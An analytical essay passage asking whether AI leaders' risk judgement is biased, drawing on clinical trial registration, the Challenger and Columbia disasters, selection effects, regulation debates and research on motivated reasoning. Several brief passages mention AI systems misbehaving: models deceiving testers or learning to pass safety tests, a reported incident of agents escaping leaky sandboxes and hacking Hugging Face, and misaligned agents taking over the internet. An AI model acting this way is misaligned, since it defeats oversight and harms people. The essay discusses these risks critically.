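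In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they could have chosen the primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported almost half of these trials as successes, which is not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Tougher comparisons did not explain the change, since about the same share of trials used a placebo (60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones). Industry money was not an obvious explanation either, because companies had contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed the results towards benefit. Better routine care may explain some of the change, since a new drug has less to add when patients are already doing well. The institute had also become more closely involved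 in designing and running the trials.

The drop remains when we leave out the trials that tracked intermediate signs such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. Those trials were more common in the earlier period, so a change in what was measured could also have explained the drop. Among the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, 7 of 14 found a benefit in the earlier period and 1 of 21 in the later one.

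Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Registration began for every trial at the same time, so their comparison cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Twelve of the 25 later trials also started before the 1997 law that created the registry, so the researchers must have registered them partway through, and some may have chosen a primary outcome long before registering.

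Studies in other areas have found less effect. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had registered plans with similar studies that did not. The registered studies had larger samples but just as many positive results.

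A stricter version, the registered report, looks more promising. The journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. These reports tend to contain fewer positive findings, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. One plausible reason is that an editor holds the researcher to the plan from the start, whereas an ordinary registration works only if somebody later compares the paper with the plan. If an AI company publishes a threshold for stopping but no outsider checks whether it stopped, its commitment is closer to an ordinary registration.

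### The space shuttle

Before Challenger, NASA's working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, and its managers at around 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The programme's later record was closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'. When Columbia broke up on its way home in 2003, it was the second shuttle lost in 113 missions, a rate of about 1 in 57. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights would have been less than one in a million. Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their figure or produced it for the outside world, so it may have reflected salesmanship as much as motivated reasoning.

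A commitment provides little protection if the people it restrains can decide what it means. NASA had safety rules, but its staff reinterpreted them as problems appeared, and Feynman traced how this happened with the rule for turbine blades in a high-pressure fuel pump. The original standard, borrowed from civil aviation, allowed an engine to run for a certain time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. NASA first applied the test to individual parts instead of whole engines. When blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although keeping the twofold margin would have meant about half that. Its officials then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA gave a reason for each change, and Feynman conceded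 that the last one might be correct.

After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. In the decade or so before the Columbia accident of 2003, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, and NASA's leaders handed some of the safety oversight to contractors. The International Space Station depended on regular shuttle flights, so the pressure to launch on schedule returned. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

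Columbia was lost less than a year and a half later, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept these strikes without sufficient engineering justification. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that safety staff had stayed silent and so could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their job. By the time of the accident, NASA had gradually returned to several practices that had preceded Challenger.

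This history is a serious problem for anyone who thinks better procedures are enough. NASA had a disaster to learn from, a detailed list of reforms and nearly seventeen years to carry them out. The reformers can correctly reply that NASA never adopted the most important reform, a safety office with its own authority. But the managers who would have lost power to that office decided how much power it got.

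### What an unprecedented catastrophe lacks

The mechanisms have worked best where people get frequent feedback. Surgeons operate every day, so a hospital soon has thousands of cases to compare with a standard. Shuttle managers had only 24 safe flights before Challenger, too few to tell whether their estimate of the risk per flight, 1 in 100,000, was more accurate than the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent (0.99^24) if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if the managers were. Establishing a risk as low as 1 in 100,000 by experience alone would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

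Anaesthetists and trial researchers also had outcomes they could count, since a patient either died or survived. Somebody could also enforce the rule, as when many major medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

People judging the risk of an AI catastrophe have neither feedback nor outcomes they can count. There is no base rate, and the companies' record so far resembles the 24 safe flights, except that each new model is more capable than the models behind that record. A leader who thinks the risk is 1 percent per release and one who thinks it is a thousand times smaller would both have expected the world to be intact by now. In the worst case, there would be no commission of inquiry afterwards and no second attempt at reform.

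A board or a government could create the power to stop the work before any disaster, but whoever held it would have to use it without the evidence that usually justifies such decisions. A hospital can show an overconfident anaesthetist the record of last year's deaths, while a safety officer at an AI company would be asking colleagues to give up a profitable release because of a catastrophe that has never happened.

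### Near misses and leading indicators

Defenders of institutional correction answer that nobody has to wait for a disaster to get evidence, because serious accidents usually follow smaller failures, which are more common and easier to count. Anaesthetists can track low blood oxygen even though deaths are too rare to study in a trial. Feynman used the same approach to estimate the chance of a shuttle engine failure, although no shuttle had been lost to one. In about 250,000 seconds of operation, including ground tests, the main engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, and 13 of those failures came in the first half. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this implied a risk of at least 1 in 500 per engine on each flight, two hundred times the managers' figure.

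AI companies could count how often a model deceives its testers, gets around a restriction or helps with an attack it should have refused. They could agree beforehand how many incidents would halt a release, and let an outsider do the counting. This would restore some of the feedback and give whoever has the power to halt a release evidence to justify doing so.

The shuttle also shows how people can treat a near miss as reassurance. On flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had partly eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight the erosion was a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials took this to mean that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. A leader who wants to release an AI model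 can similarly say after a near miss that the safeguards caught the problem. To prevent this, the company has to decide in advance what a near miss will mean.

An indicator can also improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of the 55 that Kaplan and Irvin examined, found that the drugs increased deaths. Doctors discovered the mistake only because they could count the deaths as well as the heartbeats. A company that trained its models until they stopped failing its safety tests might have made them safer or just taught them to pass the tests, and it would have no count of catastrophes to check against.

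## The view that only outside compulsion will work, and the view that nothing is distorted

NASA's managers kept their power over safety because they decided how much of it to give away. The heads of AI companies would be in the same position if they designed their own oversight, and some critics conclude that only a government can stop them. The companies' defenders also expect little from debates and reformed procedures, because they think the leaders already judge the danger about as well as anyone can.

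### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect leaders to go ahead

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI leaders don't have to be unusually flawed to build something that would kill them. Inventors have often harmed themselves with their own work. Max Valier, who built rocket-powered cars and planes, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Unlike Midgley, many AI leaders admit the danger, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for further explanations.

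One is that people get used to high risks. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 anaesthetics ended in death, and the rate hardly moved for more than two decades, even though researchers were studying the problem throughout. The legal scholars David Hyman and Charles Silver, whom the supplement quotes, think anaesthetists had got used to a rate that looked good by the standards of health care. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same thing in AI researchers who casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of doom.

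Founders also tend to be optimists, since pessimists rarely start companies. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of running into trouble at 20 percent "at worst", a figure nobody would believe. To them, an AI executive who says 20 percent sounds like someone who can't deny the risk but doesn't want to worry people. They add that no AI leader has given even a mildly detailed plan for controlling superintelligence, and that many rely on one appealing idea that is supposed to make the problem easy.

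Yudkowsky and Soares's third explanation is that leaders don't deeply believe their own warnings. Before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares see no grief or horror in the remark, and doubt that he was picturing the deaths of people he knew. They suspect that in 2015 such warnings attracted attention and money from funders who took them more seriously than the speakers did.

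They acknowledge that all this is guesswork, although they had spoken to several of the founders beforehand. If they are right about shallow belief, more argument might only produce better-worded warnings. Internal procedures would not help much either, because the people running them would have grown used to the risk.

### How the job selects its holders

Yudkowsky and Soares also think people who fully understood the danger "simply didn't start AI companies". This selection effect can make the companies' leaders too optimistic as a group, even if none of them is biased.

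Suppose 100 people could run a leading AI company and the evidence supports a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. The evidence is thin, so their estimates scatter around 30 percent in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If only those with estimates below 20 percent would take the job, that leaves about 16 people, whose average estimate is about 15 percent. An outsider would find company heads putting the risk at half what the evidence supports and might suspect motivated reasoning, even though nobody's wishes had affected their estimate.

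Suppose a critic persuades one of these leaders that the risk is 30 percent, and the leader resigns. The successor will come from the 15 who are still willing, and will probably be less worried than the person who left. With five companies to run, critics would have to persuade 12 of the 16 before any post stayed empty. A law that binds whoever holds the post avoids this problem.

The example assumes that a persuaded leader resigns and that a replacement is just as capable. A leader who stayed could slow the company down, and losing an unusually talented one might too. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining players would "snap up" the money and much of the talent.

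Selection can also favour people who are concerned about AI risk. A reader commenting on worldspiritsockpuppet's *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* noted that people who expect AI to be a very big deal are more likely to found a company around it. Such people may expect large dangers as well as large benefits. Together, the two kinds of selection would produce leaders who take the danger seriously but believe they can handle it, which is roughly how many AI leaders describe themselves.

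### Häggström's case for regulation

Häggström rules out ignorance of the risk as the reason the companies go ahead. He considers four other reasons and thinks all of them contribute. Leaders may believe that someone else will build the technology if they don't. They may believe that humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first. They may have a macho confidence that their company can solve the safety problems in time. And the market rewards companies for moving quickly.

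He supports the second reason with the companies' history. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new group wanted to do better than the last but added another competitor to the race.

Häggström stresses that explaining this conduct does not excuse it. He thinks a company that goes ahead because others will and because it is profitable is behaving antisocially, like someone who always betrays their partner in a game where both would gain from cooperating. He would tell the companies to stop, but he doubts that they would listen, since they have incentives to continue. He therefore wants "fierce regulation", first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and soon afterwards in binding international agreements. His case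 for regulation does not depend on whether he is right about the leaders' motives. Some people object that China would carry on, but he replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be any keener than American ones to destroy the world.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) makes a similar case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, without doubting Amodei's sincerity. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, like the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Karpf answers that banks have supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says he often sees Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that an evaluator working beside its staff for a fifth of their pay would eventually apply to join them. Even a well-meaning leader's plan for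 oversight could fail in this way unless somebody outside the company had power over the company.

### Governments have motives too

Governments want economic growth and military advantage, and like companies, they can fool themselves. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a state determined to win a race could well compel its companies to go faster.

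Regulators may also lack the knowledge to use their power well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei raises this problem and adds that a new technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to change course easily. He also worries that officials might block one company's model and approve another's for political reasons.

Supporters of compulsion can reply that a regulator can be biased, as long as its biases differ from the company's. An official who blocks a release does not lose a fortune in shares, and courts, legislators and voters can overrule a bad decision. Despite his worries, Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block dangerous models. He would limit that power to four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. A qualified third party would do the testing. Karnofsky sees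 no way to reach a low level of risk unless government policy plays an important part.

This reply is convincing when the government and the company want different things. It is much weaker when both want to beat China, because then neither has a reason to restrain the other. That is why Häggström wants international agreements, but no higher authority can force governments to sign them. The compulsion view therefore still relies on argument, because somebody has to persuade legislators or voters. Most of them, though, have less to lose than an AI executive by accepting that the danger is real. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West already wants to slow the race.

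### The case that AI leaders judge well

Defenders of AI leaders point first to how openly those leaders discuss the danger. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the people under threat played it down, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Most major technology executives, by contrast, play down or dismiss the risk of extinction, as *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* points out.

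Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies' openness about catastrophic risk is tactical. Cigarette companies delayed regulation by calling for more research into the harm they were doing. He argues that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians will neglect present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that some executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it.

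But the companies did not invent the fear. The researcher Katja Grace recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she had been close to the debate since at least 2009, before any of the prominent AI companies existed. Executives could still exploit a fear that others had started, and they have not always been equally open about the danger. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Altman blogged about the threat of extinction in 2015 but did not mention it when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023. The warnings are good evidence that leaders know about the danger but weaker evidence that they weigh it fairly, because a person can acknowledge a risk and still find convenient reasons to accept it.

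The defenders' second argument is that a worried person may do more good by taking part. Karnofsky thinks many of the players in the AI race don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He therefore rejects the common view that every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. By staying at the front, a careful company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out rules that governments might later impose, and tell the public what the most capable models can do.

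In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends on who builds it and how, so it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says Anthropic can also improve its rivals' behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

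A person can accept this argument without thinking the risk is low. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, that Anthropic might play an important part in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined Anthropic anyway, because he thinks working there might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also expects the world to be better off with the company than without it, though he is less sure of this than he would like and says his decision did not depend on it.

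Both men have a financial interest in this conclusion. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, and acknowledges that they and his new surroundings could distort his views. In the comments on his post, another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly influenced their decisions, and that they could not remember ever thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, which is also Cassam's point about stealthy vices.

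The third argument is that the benefits are enormous. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", a line Jack Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 445*.

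A simple calculation with invented numbers gives the idea. Someone has 40 years left to live, but would have 400 if superintelligence arrived safely, and none if it caused a catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, building it at once is better for this person than never building it whenever

(1 − p) × 400 > 40,

which holds for any p below 90 percent. A leader who reasons like this can accept a critic's estimate of the risk and still want to build.

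Comparing building now with never building makes building now look too good, though, because people could also build later. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. Building now is worth 0.8 × 400, or 320 years. Waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 400, or 370 years, to anyone who survives the wait. Bostrom's models allow for progress in safety and often still favour accepting a high risk. But they count only the interests of people who already exist, and in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he said this was not the position he would endorse all things considered. Häggström, who is 58 and might not live to benefit if the world waits, nevertheless calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

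### Sceptics about the danger itself

Some people reject the charge against AI leaders because they think the danger is small. LeCun told Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini asked about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said the agents had done what OpenAI asked, and had escaped because the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. Amodei took the same incident as a reason to slow the whole industry.

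LeCun does think that Amodei's judgement is distorted, but towards too much fear. He called Amodei "deluded" and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, meaning effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk. De Agostini (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun is more worried about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. If he is right, a campaign to make AI leaders more afraid would make their judgement worse.

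LeCun's explanation of the July incident is plausible but less reassuring than he suggests. He called such incidents "totally preventable" but also said that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. An accident that a competent company could prevent is still a danger if the companies are not competent. His standing doesn't settle the matter either, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with him, are both deeply concerned.

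### What a charge of bias can and cannot show

Yudkowsky and Soares think Amodei is far too optimistic, and LeCun thinks he is far too frightened. Each side can attribute his supposed error to self-interest. He has a motive to find the risk tolerable because he sells AI, and a motive to exaggerate it because he describes that AI as exceptionally powerful and carefully made. When he asked for binding rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. If he had opposed the rules, critics would have accused him of protecting Anthropic's profits. Since he could be accused of self-interest either way, the accusation doesn't help us find out whether he is right.

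His critics have interests too. People at AI safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and their reputations and friendships may depend on it too. Someone who has predicted doom for twenty years would find it painful to be wrong. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes two more critics of Anthropic's warnings: the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and an OpenAI executive, who attacked them in a leaked memo. Few campaigners stand to gain a billion dollars, but money is not the only thing that can distort judgement. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's post cited the argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably compromises judgement more than owning shares does.

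Even a proven bias would not refute an argument, as Yudkowsky and Soares insist despite their many criticisms of AI executives. Whether warnings are profitable has no bearing on how a superintelligent machine would behave, so people who want to know about the danger have to study the technology.

Bias does matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose an observer gives a new model an even chance of being safe. An impartial expert would approve 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones, so the expert's approval should raise the observer's probability to 82 percent. If a biased leader would approve 90 percent of safe models and 60 percent of unsafe ones, the leader's approval should raise it only to 60 percent. Approval from someone who approved everything would leave it at 50 percent. Bias therefore makes a reassurance less informative, but it does not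 turn the reassurance into evidence of danger. If the leader publishes the tests and the reasoning, outsiders can check them and rely less on the leader's word.

### Whether "others will build it anyway" is too convenient

Much of the case for taking part depends on the convenient, hard-to-check belief that rivals will build the technology regardless. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that AI researchers now often justify their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, which was not the reason they gave when OpenAI began. They argue that people who sincerely dreaded both outcomes would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Musk said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling, because each company that joins the race for this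 reason gives its rivals another competitor to cite as a reason for racing.

Defenders reply that a convenient belief can still be true. Karnofsky's reason for accepting this one is that many rivals don't share the fear that would make them stop. A leader's sincerity can also be tested, since someone who builds only because others will should welcome an enforceable agreement that restrains everyone. Amodei has asked for legislation to control the pace of AI development and for coordination with China. Altman agreed publicly on the need for pacing, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that neither had fully endorsed the plan. Their support suggests that some rivals are more willing to slow down than Karnofsky thought in 2025, but so far they had given up little.

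Amodei only partly passes this test. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first, values the benefits and believes that safe AI is possible. So even if every rival agreed to stop, he might not want to. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that all his proposals would benefit the company. Amodei explains the timing differently, saying that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple to learn from, whereas an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic's own leaders would decide whether that point had come.

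## Whether AI leaders' judgement is distorted, and whether intelligence protects against it

Anthropic's leaders would have to judge for themselves whether AI had become too dangerous to build. Like their counterparts at other companies, they are very intelligent, which could help them notice when they are reasoning towards a conclusion that suits them. Psychologists have tested whether intelligence has this effect, both in members of the public and in professionals. For some years, their best-known result suggested that intelligence made people's reasoning more biased.

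### The motivated numeracy experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked Americans to interpret an invented study of whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. One version of the results had these numbers, though participants did not see the last column:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
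| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) than of the cities without one (107 of 128). The raw counts suggest that the ban made crime worse, because 223 is larger than both the 75 beside it and the 107 below it. The prayer-room figures in Gustafsson and colleagues' experiment are misleading in the same way.

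Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Others saw the numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial, a subject few people have political feelings about. The researchers also tested everyone's numeracy, or skill with numbers.

Numerate people did much better than the rest on the skin cream question. On the gun control question, they did better than the rest only when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate.

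Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively. The hasty answer to this problem is always wrong. A numerate liberal who at first thinks the ban increased crime has a reason to look again, and then finds the right answer. If the same person at first thinks the ban reduced crime, they are satisfied, don't check, and get the problem wrong.

If this theory applies to AI companies, the leaders best able to understand a safety test would also be the best at finding fault with an unwelcome result, and hiring cleverer people would make the problem worse.

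### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) listed one team that had succeeded, in Australia, six that had failed and three with mixed findings. Kahan and a co-author had replied that the failures might come from small samples that did not represent the American public.

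Stagnaro and colleagues therefore gave the original numbers to 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, about twice as many as in the original experiment. They first checked with one of the original researchers that using this panel would address the objection. Each participant got one of five topics at random: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

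Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate participants were more accurate, but their advantage was almost exactly the same whether or not the answer suited their politics. The results therefore did not show the extra polarisation that Kahan's theory predicts. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half of participants were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. This trend runs opposite to Kahan's prediction, but it was not statistically significant.

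Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, got mixed results from 1,000 American adults. Numeracy did not increase the bias when they grouped people by party and ideology, but it did when they grouped them by whether they already thought gun control reduces crime. This could mean that numerate people trust their existing beliefs more, whatever their political loyalties, but Stagnaro and colleagues had looked for the same pattern and not found it. Yu and Opfer's participants also answered correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing, so many may not have worked out the ratios.

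Studies that used other methods mostly agree with Stagnaro and colleagues. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand showed people new evidence and compared their resulting political beliefs with those an unbiased calculation would have produced. More analytic thinkers had beliefs closer to the calculated ones. Stanovich et al. (2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence, and found that its size had very little relation to intelligence.

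A recent experiment suggests that whether intelligence protects against motivated reasoning may depend on the topic. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave people in Austria, Germany and Britain a difficult quiz about whether news items were true. People with higher IQ scores and more education did better, even on items whose correct answer went against their own views. But people at every level of ability did better on items that agreed with their views, and overall, greater ability did not shrink that difference. The effect of ability was as large as the effect of motivated reasoning only when the researchers compared people who were very low on both IQ and education with people who were very high on both.

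The exception was questions on science and public health, some of which touched on conspiracy theories. More educated people showed more motivated reasoning on these, apparently because they already held stronger opinions about science. Cefala and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of experts, whose knowledge can strengthen their wish to reach conclusions that fit their identity. They also think harder questions leave more room for motivated reasoning, because the bias in their quiz was much larger than in earlier studies with easier questions. How dangerous AI will be is a hard question, and AI leaders have built their careers on one answer to it. If the pattern holds outside the quiz, their situation is closer to the science and public health questions than to the rest of the quiz.

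Together, these experiments show that ability makes people more accurate but usually leaves the bias in place. A brilliant executive will probably make fewer mistakes about AI than an average one, but there is little reason to think the remaining mistakes would favour the company any less.

### Seeing bias in other people

Even a modest bias is hard to correct if the person who has it can't see it. People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich found this blind spot for many classic errors of judgement, and it was slightly larger in people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability.

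*The New Yorker* reported this work under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A post on the forum LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that the magazine had misread the work. West and his co-authors had written that most biases are weaker in more able people and that the blind spot was an exception.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, looked at the question again with 1,057 people in the United States and Canada. Participants read descriptions of various biases and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they and the average participant showed each one. In the first of two experiments, people rated themselves at 4.20 on average and others at 4.73. For self-interest bias the figures were 4.66 and 5.08, so people admitted to a good deal of it, but less than they attributed to others.

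In both experiments, people who did better on a test of cognitive ability tended to have a larger blind spot. The correlation was weak, at 0.20, so differences in ability would account for only about 4 percent of the variation in the size of the blind spot.

More able people might rate themselves as less biased because they are less biased. Mandel and colleagues checked this by testing participants for six biases as well as asking them how biased they were. More able participants showed less bias on three of the tests, including one for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The researchers found no such reduction for self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. An AI leader who believes they are better than most people at avoiding errors may therefore be right about many errors but wrong about self-serving bias,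 which is the one that worries critics.

Mandel and colleagues doubt, however, that the blind spot is entirely a failure of self-knowledge. Researchers usually tell participants that people tend to show a certain bias, then ask how strongly the average person shows it. Participants who give the average person a high rating may only be repeating what they have just read, which gave them no information about themselves in particular. A better test would compare how biased people say they are with how biased they actually are.

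### Auditors and hired agents

Auditors are supposed to judge a company's accounts impartially even though the company is their client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had hired them. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

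The difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly. But the client was imaginary, so no auditor stood to lose any business. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The experiment may well understate the effect of a real client.

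Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with members of the public, mostly in their twenties. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four on the sale of a company, playing the buyer, the seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients. Afterwards they privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth, and earned a bonus if they came close to the $14 million value that a panel of professors had set. Their clients would never see these estimates, so the agents no longer had a reason to please them.

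In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents and the buyers' agents read the same documents, but the sellers' agents put the value at 17.6 million dollars on average and the buyers' agents at 9.8 million. When the researchers asked how much their role had swayed them, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimate by about 0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about 0.1 million. Together, these effects would account for about 1 million of the gap of nearly 8 million.

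In the second experiment the gap was 5 million, and the agents noticed about a third of it. More than half bet that they were within 1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were.

This is stronger evidence of a blind spot than the questionnaires, because the researchers measured the bias as well as asking about it. It also shows that honesty is not enough to remove the bias, since most of it remained even when the agents were trying, for money, to give their true opinion.

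The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly between those who earned more if their client got a better price, those who hoped for future business, and those who received a fixed fee. Moore and colleagues think that answering to a client swayed the agents more than money did. The payments came to only a few dollars, so the result doesn't show that a fortune in shares is harmless. But it does suggest that paying an AI company's safety staff a fixed salary would not be enough to make them impartial if they still spent their days working for the company and defending it.

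### Why honest disagreement can look like bias

Moore and colleagues assigned participants to work for the buyer or the seller, so the two groups should have started with similar opinions. But AI leaders such as OpenAI's Altman chose their work partly because of what they already believed, and a person's existing beliefs affect how they ought to treat new evidence.

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a new model is dangerous. Before the report, everyone agrees that the evaluator has a 50 percent chance of being competent. A competent evaluator's verdict is always right, while an incompetent one's is no better than a coin toss. A critic puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 50 percent, and a founder puts it at 10 percent.

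After reading the report, the critic should raise the probability of danger from 50 to 75 percent and keep the probability that the evaluator is competent at 50 percent. The founder should raise the probability of danger from 10 to 25 percent, but lower the probability that the evaluator is competent from 50 to about 17 percent, because a coin toss is much more likely than a competent test to call a safe model dangerous.

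The founder followed the rules of probability exactly and became more worried, but the critic will think the founder attacked the evaluator because the news was bad. The founder might also have arrived at the original 10 percent through wishful thinking years earlier, and the reaction to this report would not reveal that.

Researchers call this an identification problem, because two explanations predict the same behaviour and the data can't show which is true. Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, which they tried to address by asking participants in advance what they thought each policy did. Adjusting for those answers reduced the political bias only from 9.3 points to 8.1, which suggests that prior beliefs were not the main cause.

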